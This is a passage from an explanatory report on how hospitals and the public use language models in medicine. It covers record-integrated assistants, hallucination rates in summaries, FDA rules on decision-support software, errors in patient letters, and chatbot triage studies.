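Hospitals are adopting AI without waiting for such trials. *Evaluation Frameworks for Predictive and Generative Oncology AI* (Yost, Callas and colleagues, 2026) cites American Medical Association figures showing that the share of physicians using AI in practice rose from 38 percent in 2023 to 81 percent in 2026. These figures cover scheduling and note-taking software as well as decision support.

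*Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel, 2025) describes an assistant at the Cliniques universitaires Saint-Luc in Brussels. It runs the open model Qwen3-235B on the hospital's own computers. Every prompt includes the patient's allergies, chronic conditions, medications and immunizations, taken from structured fields in the record. The software adds up to 20 internal documents, within a limit of 50,000 characters, and can also fetch documents from other hospitals and medical literature.

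Each structured entry shows when it was recorded, so the model can allow for old information being out of date. The date doesn't help with false entries. A heart attack that doctors had ruled out, if recorded as a diagnosis, would enter every conversation about that patient. Missing data also caused problems. In one case, the assistant left out pathology results because the hospital's software had not indexed them correctly.

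Between May and October 2025, 1,028 doctors, nurses and students started 14,910 conversations. A model classified each conversation by its opening message:

| Purpose | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Finding specific information | 36.8% |
| Summarizing | 26.5% |
| Writing notes | 20.7% |
| Clinical decision support | 11.0% |
| Other | 5.0% |

The small share for decision support understates the assistant's influence on decisions, because a doctor who asks which drugs a patient takes may prescribe based on the reply. During an earlier pilot with 28 physicians, one user complained that the assistant seemed to confuse preventive with therapeutic doses of anticlotting drugs. Another found mistakes in its calculation of a bleeding-risk score, although its conclusion was right. In a different case, it suggested tuberculosis, which the doctors had not considered.

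Griot and colleagues deliberately did not measure patient outcomes or time saved, so their figures show that staff used the assistant but not whether it improved care. The figures also provide little evidence about accuracy, because users rated under 1 percent of the replies after the hospital-wide launch, giving 90 positive and 100 negative ratings. People may be more likely to rate very good or very bad replies, and they can't report an error they don't notice.

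### Invented details in a summary tool

A systematic check can find many more errors than voluntary ratings. In an August 2026 preprint, Bodanki and colleagues evaluated a tool that summarizes patient records inside Epic, a widely used hospital record system. Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) reports the results for 706 summaries from seven hospitals in one health system. The summaries drew on an average of 5.8 percent of the available notes.

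The researchers built a program that splits summaries into single facts and looks for invented ones. It flagged 11.79 percent of 40,452 facts in 671 summaries, or about seven of the 60 facts in a typical summary. Yesil Science treats all the flagged facts as fabrications, but some may be false alarms. In a check of five summaries, physicians disagreed with the program on about 3 percent of the facts. If that rate held throughout, the true figure could range from about 9 percent, if every disagreement was a false alarm, to about 15 percent, if every one was a missed invention. Five summaries are too few to establish the true figure, and the results don't show how many of the invented facts could have harmed a patient.

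The 5.8 percent figure also needs careful interpretation. Hospital notes repeat one another, so a good summary doesn't have to draw on all of them, but the tool may skip the only note that records an important fact, such as a warfarin prescription.

The tool was also inconsistent. Only 37.9 percent of 385 pairs of repeated summaries matched in meaning, so two doctors could read different histories of the same patient on the same day.

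In a survey, 97.8 percent of clinicians found the tool easy to use, and 45.9 percent felt comfortable relying on it with little verification. Given the error rate, the bigger worry is that nearly half were willing to check so little, although Yesil Science presents that figure as a sign of distrust.

*What CIOs need to trust ChatGPT's Epic integration* (Bruce, 2026) reports that OpenAI's ChatGPT for Healthcare now connects to Epic. The Brussels and Epic results can't be used to predict the integration's accuracy, since it uses different models and software.

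### General models and specialized products

Hospitals can also buy products made for clinicians, many of which answer from a curated collection of medical literature. *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath et al., 2025) compared two of these products, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, with GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The general-purpose models did better on 1,000 test items, and GPT-5 scored highest.

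Half of the comparison used exam questions, on which strong models gain little from retrieved documents. The other half used HealthBench, a set of health conversations that OpenAI developed with physicians, which may have favored OpenAI's GPT-5. Neither half tested whether a doctor could find and check the source of an answer, which is a main selling point of the specialized products. Still, the result shows that specialized medical products do not necessarily give better answers than general models.

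Companies that sell specialized tools report the opposite. *Popular AI models get medication doses wrong, some dangerously* (Hughes, 2026) describes research by Doximity, a clinical AI company, in which its own dose-checking tool outperformed general models. Because Doximity sells the tool, an independent group should repeat the test and give the general models the same drug references. Package inserts greatly reduced errors in the prescription review described earlier, so a model without them is at a disadvantage whether it is general or medical.

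Test scores on medical knowledge are a poor basis for choosing either kind of product. UVA Research News' *Study Finds AI Still Falls Short on Safety* (2026) reports on MedGuard, a set of 1,000 questions about fairness, privacy, misleading prompts and similar risks. Sixteen general and medical models consistently did better on ordinary medical questions than on MedGuard. Changing only a patient's race or sex often changed the models' predictions of death or cost. Instructing the models to behave safely brought limited and inconsistent improvement.

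### Whether a clinician can review the basis for advice

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some decision support software as a medical device. Since 2016, US law has exempted software that meets four conditions. The software must not analyze medical images or signals, must work with medical information such as patient records or guidelines, and must give recommendations to a health professional rather than a patient. It must also let the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't have to rely primarily on the software.

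The FDA revised its guidance on these conditions in January 2026. To meet the last one, developers should explain in plain language what the software is for, which patient data it needs, how it reaches its recommendations and how well it performed in testing. The software should also alert the clinician to missing or unusual data. The FDA is stricter about urgent decisions because the clinician may not have time to review the recommendation. Advice about anticlotting drugs for the patient in the emergency note would therefore probably not qualify for the exemption. The developer could still sell the software, but would have to comply with the rules for devices.

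Codes and citations help with such a review but are unlikely to be enough by themselves:

| What the doctor sees | What the doctor can check | What may remain hidden |
|---|---|---|
| "22298006, myocardial infarction" | Which concept the software used | That the note only says "rule out" |
| A guideline passage recommending a drug | Whether the passage supports the advice | A later chapter on patients taking warfarin |
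| A list of the patient data in the prompt | Whether warfarin is on it | Whether it influenced the answer |

The last row is particularly difficult with language models. A pharmacist can read the rule behind a conventional drug alert, but a language model's written explanation may not describe how it reached the answer. The doctor would therefore have to judge the advice directly against the guideline and the patient's record.

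The legal condition also concerns what the software enables clinicians to do, so a product that provides every source could meet it even if busy doctors never opened them. The experiments on automation bias suggest that hospitals should measure how often their staff detect wrong advice, whatever the product's legal status.

Other countries have handled these tools differently. The Brussels hospital's assistant shows clickable sources for every answer, and the hospital notified the Belgian regulator of it as an in-house medical device under European rules. Kenya's device regulator decided that AI Consult was outside its remit. The American rules may change again. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Health IT news and digital transformation trends*, Senator Bill Cassidy has released a draft bill to clarify which federal agency oversees AI tools in health care. A recent federal rule also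 removed some disclosure requirements for certified record systems, although Epic says it will keep giving hospitals documentation on its AI.

### What incident reports can show

Hospitals depend partly on staff to report a tool's mistakes once it is in use. Taylor (2026) reports in *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors* that ECRI, an American patient safety organization, has opened its reporting network to AI-related risks. Reports from many hospitals can reveal a fault that each has seen only once. A detailed report can also show where an error began, for example in an outdated code, a failed search or a doctor's decision to ignore a warning.

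Such reports can't show how often a tool fails. Suppose there are 20 reports about one assistant and five about another. The first may be less accurate, or it may have ten times as many users, or the hospitals that use it may encourage reporting. Calculating a failure rate would require counting the answers each tool gave and checking answers that nobody reported.

People also report visible failures more readily than silent ones. If an assistant left warfarin out of a summary, the omission would be as hard to notice as the Boston hospital's missing thyroid test reminders.

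Changes to the model make incident reports harder to interpret. Yost and colleagues warn that companies update commercial models without notice, and cite one whose accuracy on a simple task fell from 84 to 51 percent in four months. Each report should therefore record the model version, the terminology release and the documents the software retrieved, so that investigators can try to reproduce the error. Griot and colleagues suggest that hospitals also review randomly chosen conversations, which would include mistakes that no user noticed.

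## Explaining diagnoses and treatment to patients

Hospitals also use language models to write for patients. *Impact of GPT-4–Generated Discharge Letters on Patients’ Medical Comprehension* cites estimates that up to 78 percent of patients misunderstand key parts of their care or discharge instructions. About half of those who take several drugs misinterpret at least one dosage instruction. Plainer text could prevent some of these mistakes, but it can also introduce new ones that patients would struggle to notice.

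### From coded record to patient letter

Software that writes from a coded record first chooses the codes that matter to the patient. It then replaces the technical names with everyday ones, adds advice and adjusts the reading level. Each step can change the meaning, as these invented examples show:

| In the record | In the patient's letter | What the letter leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| "r/o MI" | "You had a heart attack." | The doctor only suspected one |
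| I21.9, mapped from myocardial necrosis | "You had a heart attack." | A drug damaged the heart muscle |
| "Alcoholic cirrhosis, Child C" | "You have a liver disease." | The disease is severe |
| "One tablet if pain returns, maximum three a day" | "Take one tablet for pain." | The daily limit |

Billing codes are a risky basis for explaining diagnoses to patients, even when coders follow every rule. American coders must code an inpatient's "probable" heart attack as confirmed, so a program that translates the code into plain English will produce a letter that wrongly presents the diagnosis as certain. Emergency codes can also mislead, because some record a suspicion that doctors later ruled out.

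### Everyday names for coded terms

SNOMED CT lists "heart attack" as a synonym for myocardial infarction, but many concepts have no name that a layperson would recognize. Developers can look for a familiar name in a consumer vocabulary, which links everyday expressions to technical terms. George Washington University's *Consumer Health Vocabulary Initiative* gives the example of "rash" for "exanthema".

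UMLS includes the Consumer Health Vocabulary, which covers slang and misspellings as well as ordinary words, according to the National Library of Medicine. The version in UMLS dates from 2011, so it has no everyday name for COVID-19. It also contains incorrect mappings, which *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* (2026) excluded before combining the vocabulary with newer plain-language lists into a dictionary of 71,386 pairs of terms.

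A system that uses a consumer vocabulary may still take much of its wording from the language model. *MEDLAYXPLAIN* (2026) describes a collection of medical image captions with an expert and a lay version of each. Consumer vocabularies had no entry for 404 of the concepts (16.8 percent), mostly rare anatomical structures and technical descriptions of scans. The language model also supplied 11 of the 15 most common substitutions, such as "liver" for "hepatic".

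Some of the model's choices were clear improvements. The vocabulary's everyday term for "lesion" was "lesions", whereas the model replaced "lesion" with phrases such as "growth" or "abnormal area" in 98 percent of cases. But these two phrases are not interchangeable, because a lesion can be a harmless scar and a patient who reads "growth" may fear cancer.

The Dutch edition of SNOMED CT marks some names as suitable for patients, and a terminology server can return them. This lets software copy an approved name instead of having a model invent one. However, SNOMED International's *SNOMED CT Managed Service* (2023) warns that not every concept has such a name. A Dutch pilot project in 2023 and 2024 added only a few new explanations, according to SNOMED International.

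Writing good explanations for patients takes time because someone has to test them with readers. The Dutch medicines regulator (MEB) maintains a separate list of terms for the leaflets in medicine packages, which it expanded from about 350 to more than 500 terms (MEB, 2023). It commissioned Pharos, a Dutch center on health inequality, to test the terms with people who have trouble reading and writing.

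### Broader terms that hide severity

When a diagnosis has no everyday name, software can move up the SNOMED CT hierarchy until it reaches a concept that has one. Van Mens, de Keizer and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Clarifying Diagnoses to Laymen*, using the list of diagnoses that Dutch hospitals record. Their program collected all broader concepts with patient-friendly names, kept the most specific ones and dropped any that merely repeated a word in the diagnosis. For aortic valve stenosis, it kept "heart valve disorder" and discarded the broader "heart disease".

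Of the 21,426 diagnoses on the full list, 12,453 had so far been linked to SNOMED CT. Only 150 of these (1.2 percent) had a patient-friendly synonym that differed from the medical name. Adding broader terms raised the share with some explanation to 71 percent of the linked diagnoses, or about 41 percent of the full list.

The method saves work because many diagnoses share an explanation. The 8,797 diagnoses with broader terms had only 735 different combinations of them, or one for every 12 diagnoses on average. But shared explanations can be too general. One example in the study explains agranulocytosis as "an immune system disorder". That is true, but agranulocytosis is a severe shortage of infection-fighting white blood cells, and a patient who has it needs urgent care for a fever. Someone with a mild immune disorder could receive the same explanation.

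*Diagnosis clarification by generalization to patient-friendly terms and definitions* (van Mens, Martens and colleagues, 2022) is a later validation study in which two raters judged 1,131 of these explanations. They found errors in 12.7 percent and considered 14.3 percent unacceptable to show to a patient. The worst gave wrong information and might cause needless worry. Most errors came from the patient-friendly names and definitions, and a single bad definition can affect every diagnosis beneath it in the hierarchy. Others came from the mappings, the hierarchy and the program.

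The raters often disagreed. Their agreement was 0.34 for correctness and 0.43 for acceptability, on a scale where 1 is perfect, so another pair of clinicians might have approved a noticeably different set of explanations.

Patients who rated the explanations in a Dutch teaching hospital's online portal gave them a median of 6 out of 7. They rated explanations based on broader terms slightly lower than direct synonyms. Only 8 percent of those who opened an explanation rated one. Patients also can't tell from a clear explanation whether it omits something important.

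### Keeping a suspicion a suspicion

If entity linking reduces "r/o MI" (rule out myocardial infarction) in the emergency note to 22298006, the SNOMED CT code for myocardial infarction, a terminology server will correctly return "heart attack" as an everyday name for that code. The letter will then be false, because it will present a heart attack as a diagnosis when the clinician only meant to rule one out.

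One safeguard is to instruct the model to preserve uncertainty. *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (2026), a study of AI-written notes that overstate diagnoses, used a prompt for hospital summaries that told the model to keep expressions such as "possible" and "cannot be excluded", and to keep negated findings negated. This only helps if the model's input includes the uncertainty, which a list of codes without a field for suspected diagnoses leaves out.

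*Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (2026) compared clinicians' final notes with drafts by AI software that listens to consultations. In the passages that clinicians rewrote, they added cautious wording more often than they removed it. The drafts may have been too certain, or the clinicians may have been protecting themselves. Either way, a letter generated from the unedited draft would not include those changes.

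Developers can also limit how the model uses retrieved text. The system in *From Structured Records to Patient Narratives* (2026) searches a collection of medical terms with lay definitions and adds up to three of them to the prompt. The model may use them only to explain and word the summary, not as new evidence about the patient. This reduces the risk that the model presents a general description of heart attacks as a fact about the patient, but it doesn't protect against a false diagnosis already in the record.

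### What a reading-level score measures

Developers often set a target reading level, usually with the Flesch-Kincaid formula:

grade = 0.39 × (words ÷ sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables ÷ words) − 15.59

The result is meant to match an American school grade. The formula counts only words, sentences and syllables, so it can't detect a false statement. Here are the scores for three sentences that a model might write about the emergency patient:

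| Sentence | Words | Syllables | Grade | Accurate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "You had a heart attack." | 5 | 6 | 0.5 | No |
| "Your doctors suspected a heart attack." | 6 | 10 | 6.4 | Yes |
| "We checked if you had a heart attack." | 8 | 9 | 0.8 | Yes |

The false sentence has the best readability score. The last sentence is true and nearly as easy to read, so a sentence can be both accurate and simple, but optimizing a model for this score would still favor the false one. Deleting a warning from a long sentence also improves the score.

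*Medical Knowledge Simplification for Patients in the Era of LLMs* (2026) describes a diabetes question-answering system that retrieves passages from sources such as WHO and American diabetes guidelines. The system tries again if an answer scores above a grade 6 reading level. Its prompt includes about 30 fixed substitutions, such as "heart attack" for "myocardial infarction". The developer compiled the list by hand, choosing the technical terms that most often pushed answers above grade 6.

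The list replaces "glycated haemoglobin" with "blood sugar test", which could also mean a finger-prick test. Glycated haemoglobin reflects average blood sugar over roughly the past three months, whereas a finger-prick test measures it at one moment. A patient who confuses the two may compare numbers that have different units and targets. "Three-month blood sugar test" would keep the distinction and be almost as easy to understand.

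People's ratings of a text also don't measure what they learned from it. In *Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Clinical Summaries Through a Dual-Perspective Framework*, GPT-4o mini summarized the notes of 50 children in a cardiac intensive care unit. Cardiologists rated accuracy and omissions, and parents of heart patients rated readability and helpfulness. Dividing the ratings this way was sensible, but the parents were reading about other people's children, and their readability ratings don't show that they understood the summaries.

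### Tests of what readers understood

Several studies have tested readers' understanding directly, and most of the results favor AI-written text. *Comprehension of an artificial intelligence-generated discharge letter versus a traditional discharge letter*, a study from Turin, compared a conventional letter with one that GPT-4 had written to be easy to follow. Participants answered questions about the diagnosis, treatment, tests and follow-up. Among 341 adults recruited online, the median comprehension score was 4 with the AI letter and 2 with the conventional one. Among 791 medical and nursing students, the scores were 4 and 3.

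Even people with medical training therefore found the conventional letter harder. But the participants weren't reading about their own illness, and the researchers assigned letters by whether a person's age was odd or even, not at random. The study used only one letter of each kind, so the result may also depend on how bad the conventional letter was.

In the GPT-4 discharge letter study mentioned at the start of this section, 48 people trained to play patients read both kinds of letter in a randomized crossover design. *AI patient letters improve discharge understanding* reports that the AI letters improved comprehension most for medication and practical arrangements. Readers still often missed advice on preventing complications and on managing their disease through daily habits. For a patient on warfarin, such advice would include the warning signs of bleeding.

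In *Large language models (LLMs) substantially improved patient comprehension of discharge summaries*, Cheng (2026) describes a study by Kumar and colleagues in which plain-language versions of discharge notes improved both how well patients felt they understood and their measured comprehension. The benefit was especially clear in patients with limited health literacy. In *Artificial intelligence-generated pre-visit summaries improved communication outcomes in neurosurgical consultations*, Cheng (2026) writes that patients who received a summary before seeing a neurosurgeon reported better interactions.

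These gains don't guarantee that the text was true. A reader who answers "heart attack" after reading "You had a heart attack" has understood the letter, even if the diagnosis is wrong. *AI tools to simplify medical reports for patients* (healthcare-in-europe, 2026) reports that researchers at the Universidad Carlos III de Madrid tested several models on simplifying medical reports and found that invented content, oversimplification and incoherence remained problems. A useful test would therefore compare what the patient understood with what the record supports.

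### Errors in discharge papers

Patient letters usually start from a summary written for other clinicians, so errors in that summary can reach the patient too. In an early study, Kornblith (2025) and other researchers at the University of California, San Francisco had GPT-4 summarize 100 emergency visits. Only 33 percent of the summaries were free of errors. Invented details appeared in 42 percent, and 47 percent omitted clinically relevant information. The average potential for harm was low, at 0.57 out of 7, and only three errors had the potential for permanent harm or worse.

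The fabrications and inaccuracies were most common in the plan for what should happen next, which is also the part a patient is most likely to act on. These GPT-4 rates are now mainly of historical interest.

Doctors' summaries have faults too. *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* compared AI and doctors' summaries of 100 hospital stays at the same university. The AI summaries averaged 2.9 errors and the doctors' averaged 1.8, but reviewers liked both equally. In a later British study, 12 doctors assessed summaries of 1,294 stays without knowing whether a clinician or GPT-4o mini had written them. They approved 92 percent of GPT-4o mini's summaries with only minor changes, compared with 70 percent of the clinicians', according to Imperial College London's *Could AI improve discharge summaries*.

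Editing by a doctor doesn't always improve an AI draft. JUCM, an urgent care journal, reports on a South Korean study in which six emergency physicians wrote discharge notes both by hand and by editing AI drafts. The edited notes were more complete and more correct than the handwritten ones, but slightly less complete than the unedited drafts (4.23 out of 5 against 4.34), apparently because the doctors had cut some useful information.

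*Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) describes a trial in a pediatric emergency department that looked more closely at what doctors correct. The researchers randomly assigned 153 children's discharge documents to either a standard template or a draft by an open model running on the hospital's own computers, and analyzed 117 cases. Doctors edited 48 of the 58 AI drafts before signing them.

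| Error in the AI drafts | Number found | Doctors corrected | Left in the signed documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported addition | 22 | 18 | 4 |
| Wrongly expanded abbreviation | 22 | 6 | 16 |

A doctor who remembers the visit will notice an unsupported addition more easily than a wrongly expanded abbreviation, which replaces something that was in the notes and often looks plausible. If a model expands "MI" to "mitral insufficiency", a code lookup will not flag the error either. A better check would list every abbreviation the model expanded next to the original text, so the doctor could review each one.

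Families' understanding agreed with the record almost equally well in the two groups (difference −0.01, 95 percent confidence interval −0.12 to 0.10). The researchers judged none of the discrepancies in the final physician-facing records seriously consequential. But with only 58 AI-drafted cases, serious errors in up to about 5 percent of documents could have gone unseen. The trial took place in a single hospital and lost nearly a quarter of its participants before the analysis.

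### Why patients are less likely to catch an error

A doctor who reads "myocardial infarction" in a summary can check it against the troponin result and the electrocardiogram. The patient may have access to both but not know what they mean. The patient also does not know what a good letter should contain, so will not notice if it omits a warning about taking painkillers with warfarin. Simplifying the letter makes this worse by removing technical details that another clinician could have used to spot the mistake.

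After a frightening night in an emergency department, a patient can also easily believe a mistaken "You had a heart attack." The patient may repeat it to the next doctor, who records it as medical history. The old record and the patient then seem to be independent sources for the false diagnosis, although both go back to the same error.

Patients know their own lives, so they can often tell that a drug list is out of date or that an operation never happened. In the Dutch hospital portal, one user commented that they did not have the listed diagnosis, and the clinician had confirmed this. Hospitals can make such corrections easier by asking patients specific questions, such as whether their medicine list is right, and sending the replies to someone who can change the record.

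Links to the source may also help. After residents at NYU Langone missed errors in AI-written summaries, the hospital linked every fact in them to its source, according to Becker's Hospital Review. Patients who follow these links would still need someone to explain abbreviations such as "r/o MI".

### Members of the public asking chatbots

Many people consult chatbots about their health without involving a hospital. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, an Oxford-led team (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this helps. They gave 1,298 people in Britain written medical scenarios and asked what might be wrong and what to do, such as staying at home or calling an ambulance. Participants used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, except for a control group, who used any source they liked.

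| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, on average | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

People with a chatbot did no better than the control group. Participants often gave the model incomplete information, and they didn't always adopt its correct suggestions. Two participants described similar symptoms of a brain bleed, but one was advised to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

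All three models are now outdated, and newer ones may ask better questions. But the experiment shows why a model's score on complete, well-written cases is a poor guide to how much it will help the public. The same applies to retrieval. In Kim and colleagues' tests, it found only about half of the facts needed to answer patients' questions, even though those questions were already written down.

A model can also fail when it has all the details. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy et al., 2026) tested the health service that OpenAI launched in January 2026 on 60 cases written by clinicians, varying the circumstances of each to obtain 960 responses. The service recommended care that was not urgent enough in 52 percent of the emergencies. It recognized classic emergencies such as stroke, but it advised some patients with diabetic ketoacidosis,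 a life-threatening complication of diabetes, to see a doctor within a day or two. Its advice on borderline cases often became less urgent when a friend or relative played down the symptoms.

The 52 percent figure does not measure how often real users receive dangerous advice, because the study deliberately included difficult cases, its emergencies were variations on a few stories, and OpenAI has since released newer models. Still, someone alone at home who receives poor triage advice may wait, whereas a clinician can examine the patient.

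Neither study tested grounding in a medical terminology, and such grounding would not have solved the main problem in the Oxford experiment. Suppose the man from the emergency note goes home and asks a chatbot whether he can take aspirin for his chest pain, without mentioning warfarin. Looking up "aspirin" and "chest pain" in SNOMED CT will not reveal that he takes warfarin. His medical record could, and ChatGPT Health lets users connect theirs. But the chatbot would then also receive any false heart attack code from his visit.
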